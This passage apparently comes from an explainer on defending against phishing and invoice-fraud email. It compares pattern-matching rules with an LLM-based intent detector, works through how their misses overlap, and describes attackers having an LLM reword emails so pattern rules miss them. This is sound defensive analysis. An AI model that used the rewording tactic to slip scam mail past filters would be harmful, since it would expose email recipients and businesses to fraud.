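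The formula understates the risk because it ignores that attackers can collect several methods and release a new one after each repair. It also assumes that every attacker can evade the detector as soon as one succeeds. This overstates the risk, since a method takes time to spread and a quick repair may come before most attackers have heard of it.

### Dividing the work between patterns and intent

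Pattern-matching rules are well suited to quick repairs. A rule that blocks a known phone number or a phrase from a scam kit takes almost no computing power and, if carefully chosen, rarely flags legitimate mail. When it does, an analyst can see which rule was responsible and delete it.

A detector that judges intent can catch wording that no rule covers, but each verdict takes more computation and its mistakes are harder to trace. It may give a reason, as Llama 3 did when it passed a phishing email because the email lacked urgency, but nobody can delete that reason as they could a rule. Correcting the detector usually means retraining it, which can change other verdicts. After Sangfor's filter was trained on one kind of misinformation, its F1 on a separate set of jailbreaks fell from 78% to 71%.

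A sensible approach is to use patterns to block known attacks within minutes, have the intent-level detector classify everything else, and retrain it on whatever it missed. The patterns won't save much computing, though, because if 1% of emails are malicious, nearly all the mail still goes to the more compute-intensive detector.

How much the two catch together depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose that, of 100 malicious emails, patterns catch 60 and an intent-level detector catches 80, and that the system blocks anything either one flags:

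| How the misses overlap | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|
| The intent-level detector catches everything the patterns catch | 80 |
| The misses are independent | 92 |
| The patterns catch everything the intent-level detector misses | 100 |

The two detection rates are the same in every row, so a defender can't judge from them whether combining the detectors is worthwhile. The defender has to count how many of one detector's misses the other catches, and how many false alarms the two share. If the patterns flag 10 of 9,900 benign emails and the intent-level detector flags 99, the combination flags up to 109, even in the top row, where adding patterns catches nothing extra.

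A count based on old attacks can also mislead, because attackers can change what they send next. Suppose the misses are independent today and the combination catches 92 emails. The attackers then have an LLM reword every email, and the patterns catch none of them. Even if rewording has no effect on the intent-level detector, the combination now catches only the 80 emails that this detector catches alone. The patterns still stop attackers who reuse old emails.

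To keep catching messages that the first detector misses, the second detector needs evidence that attackers can't change by rewording, such as Dana's payment records. A check against those records would also stop requests from every honest supplier that changes banks, so Dana would have to phone each supplier at the number already on file.
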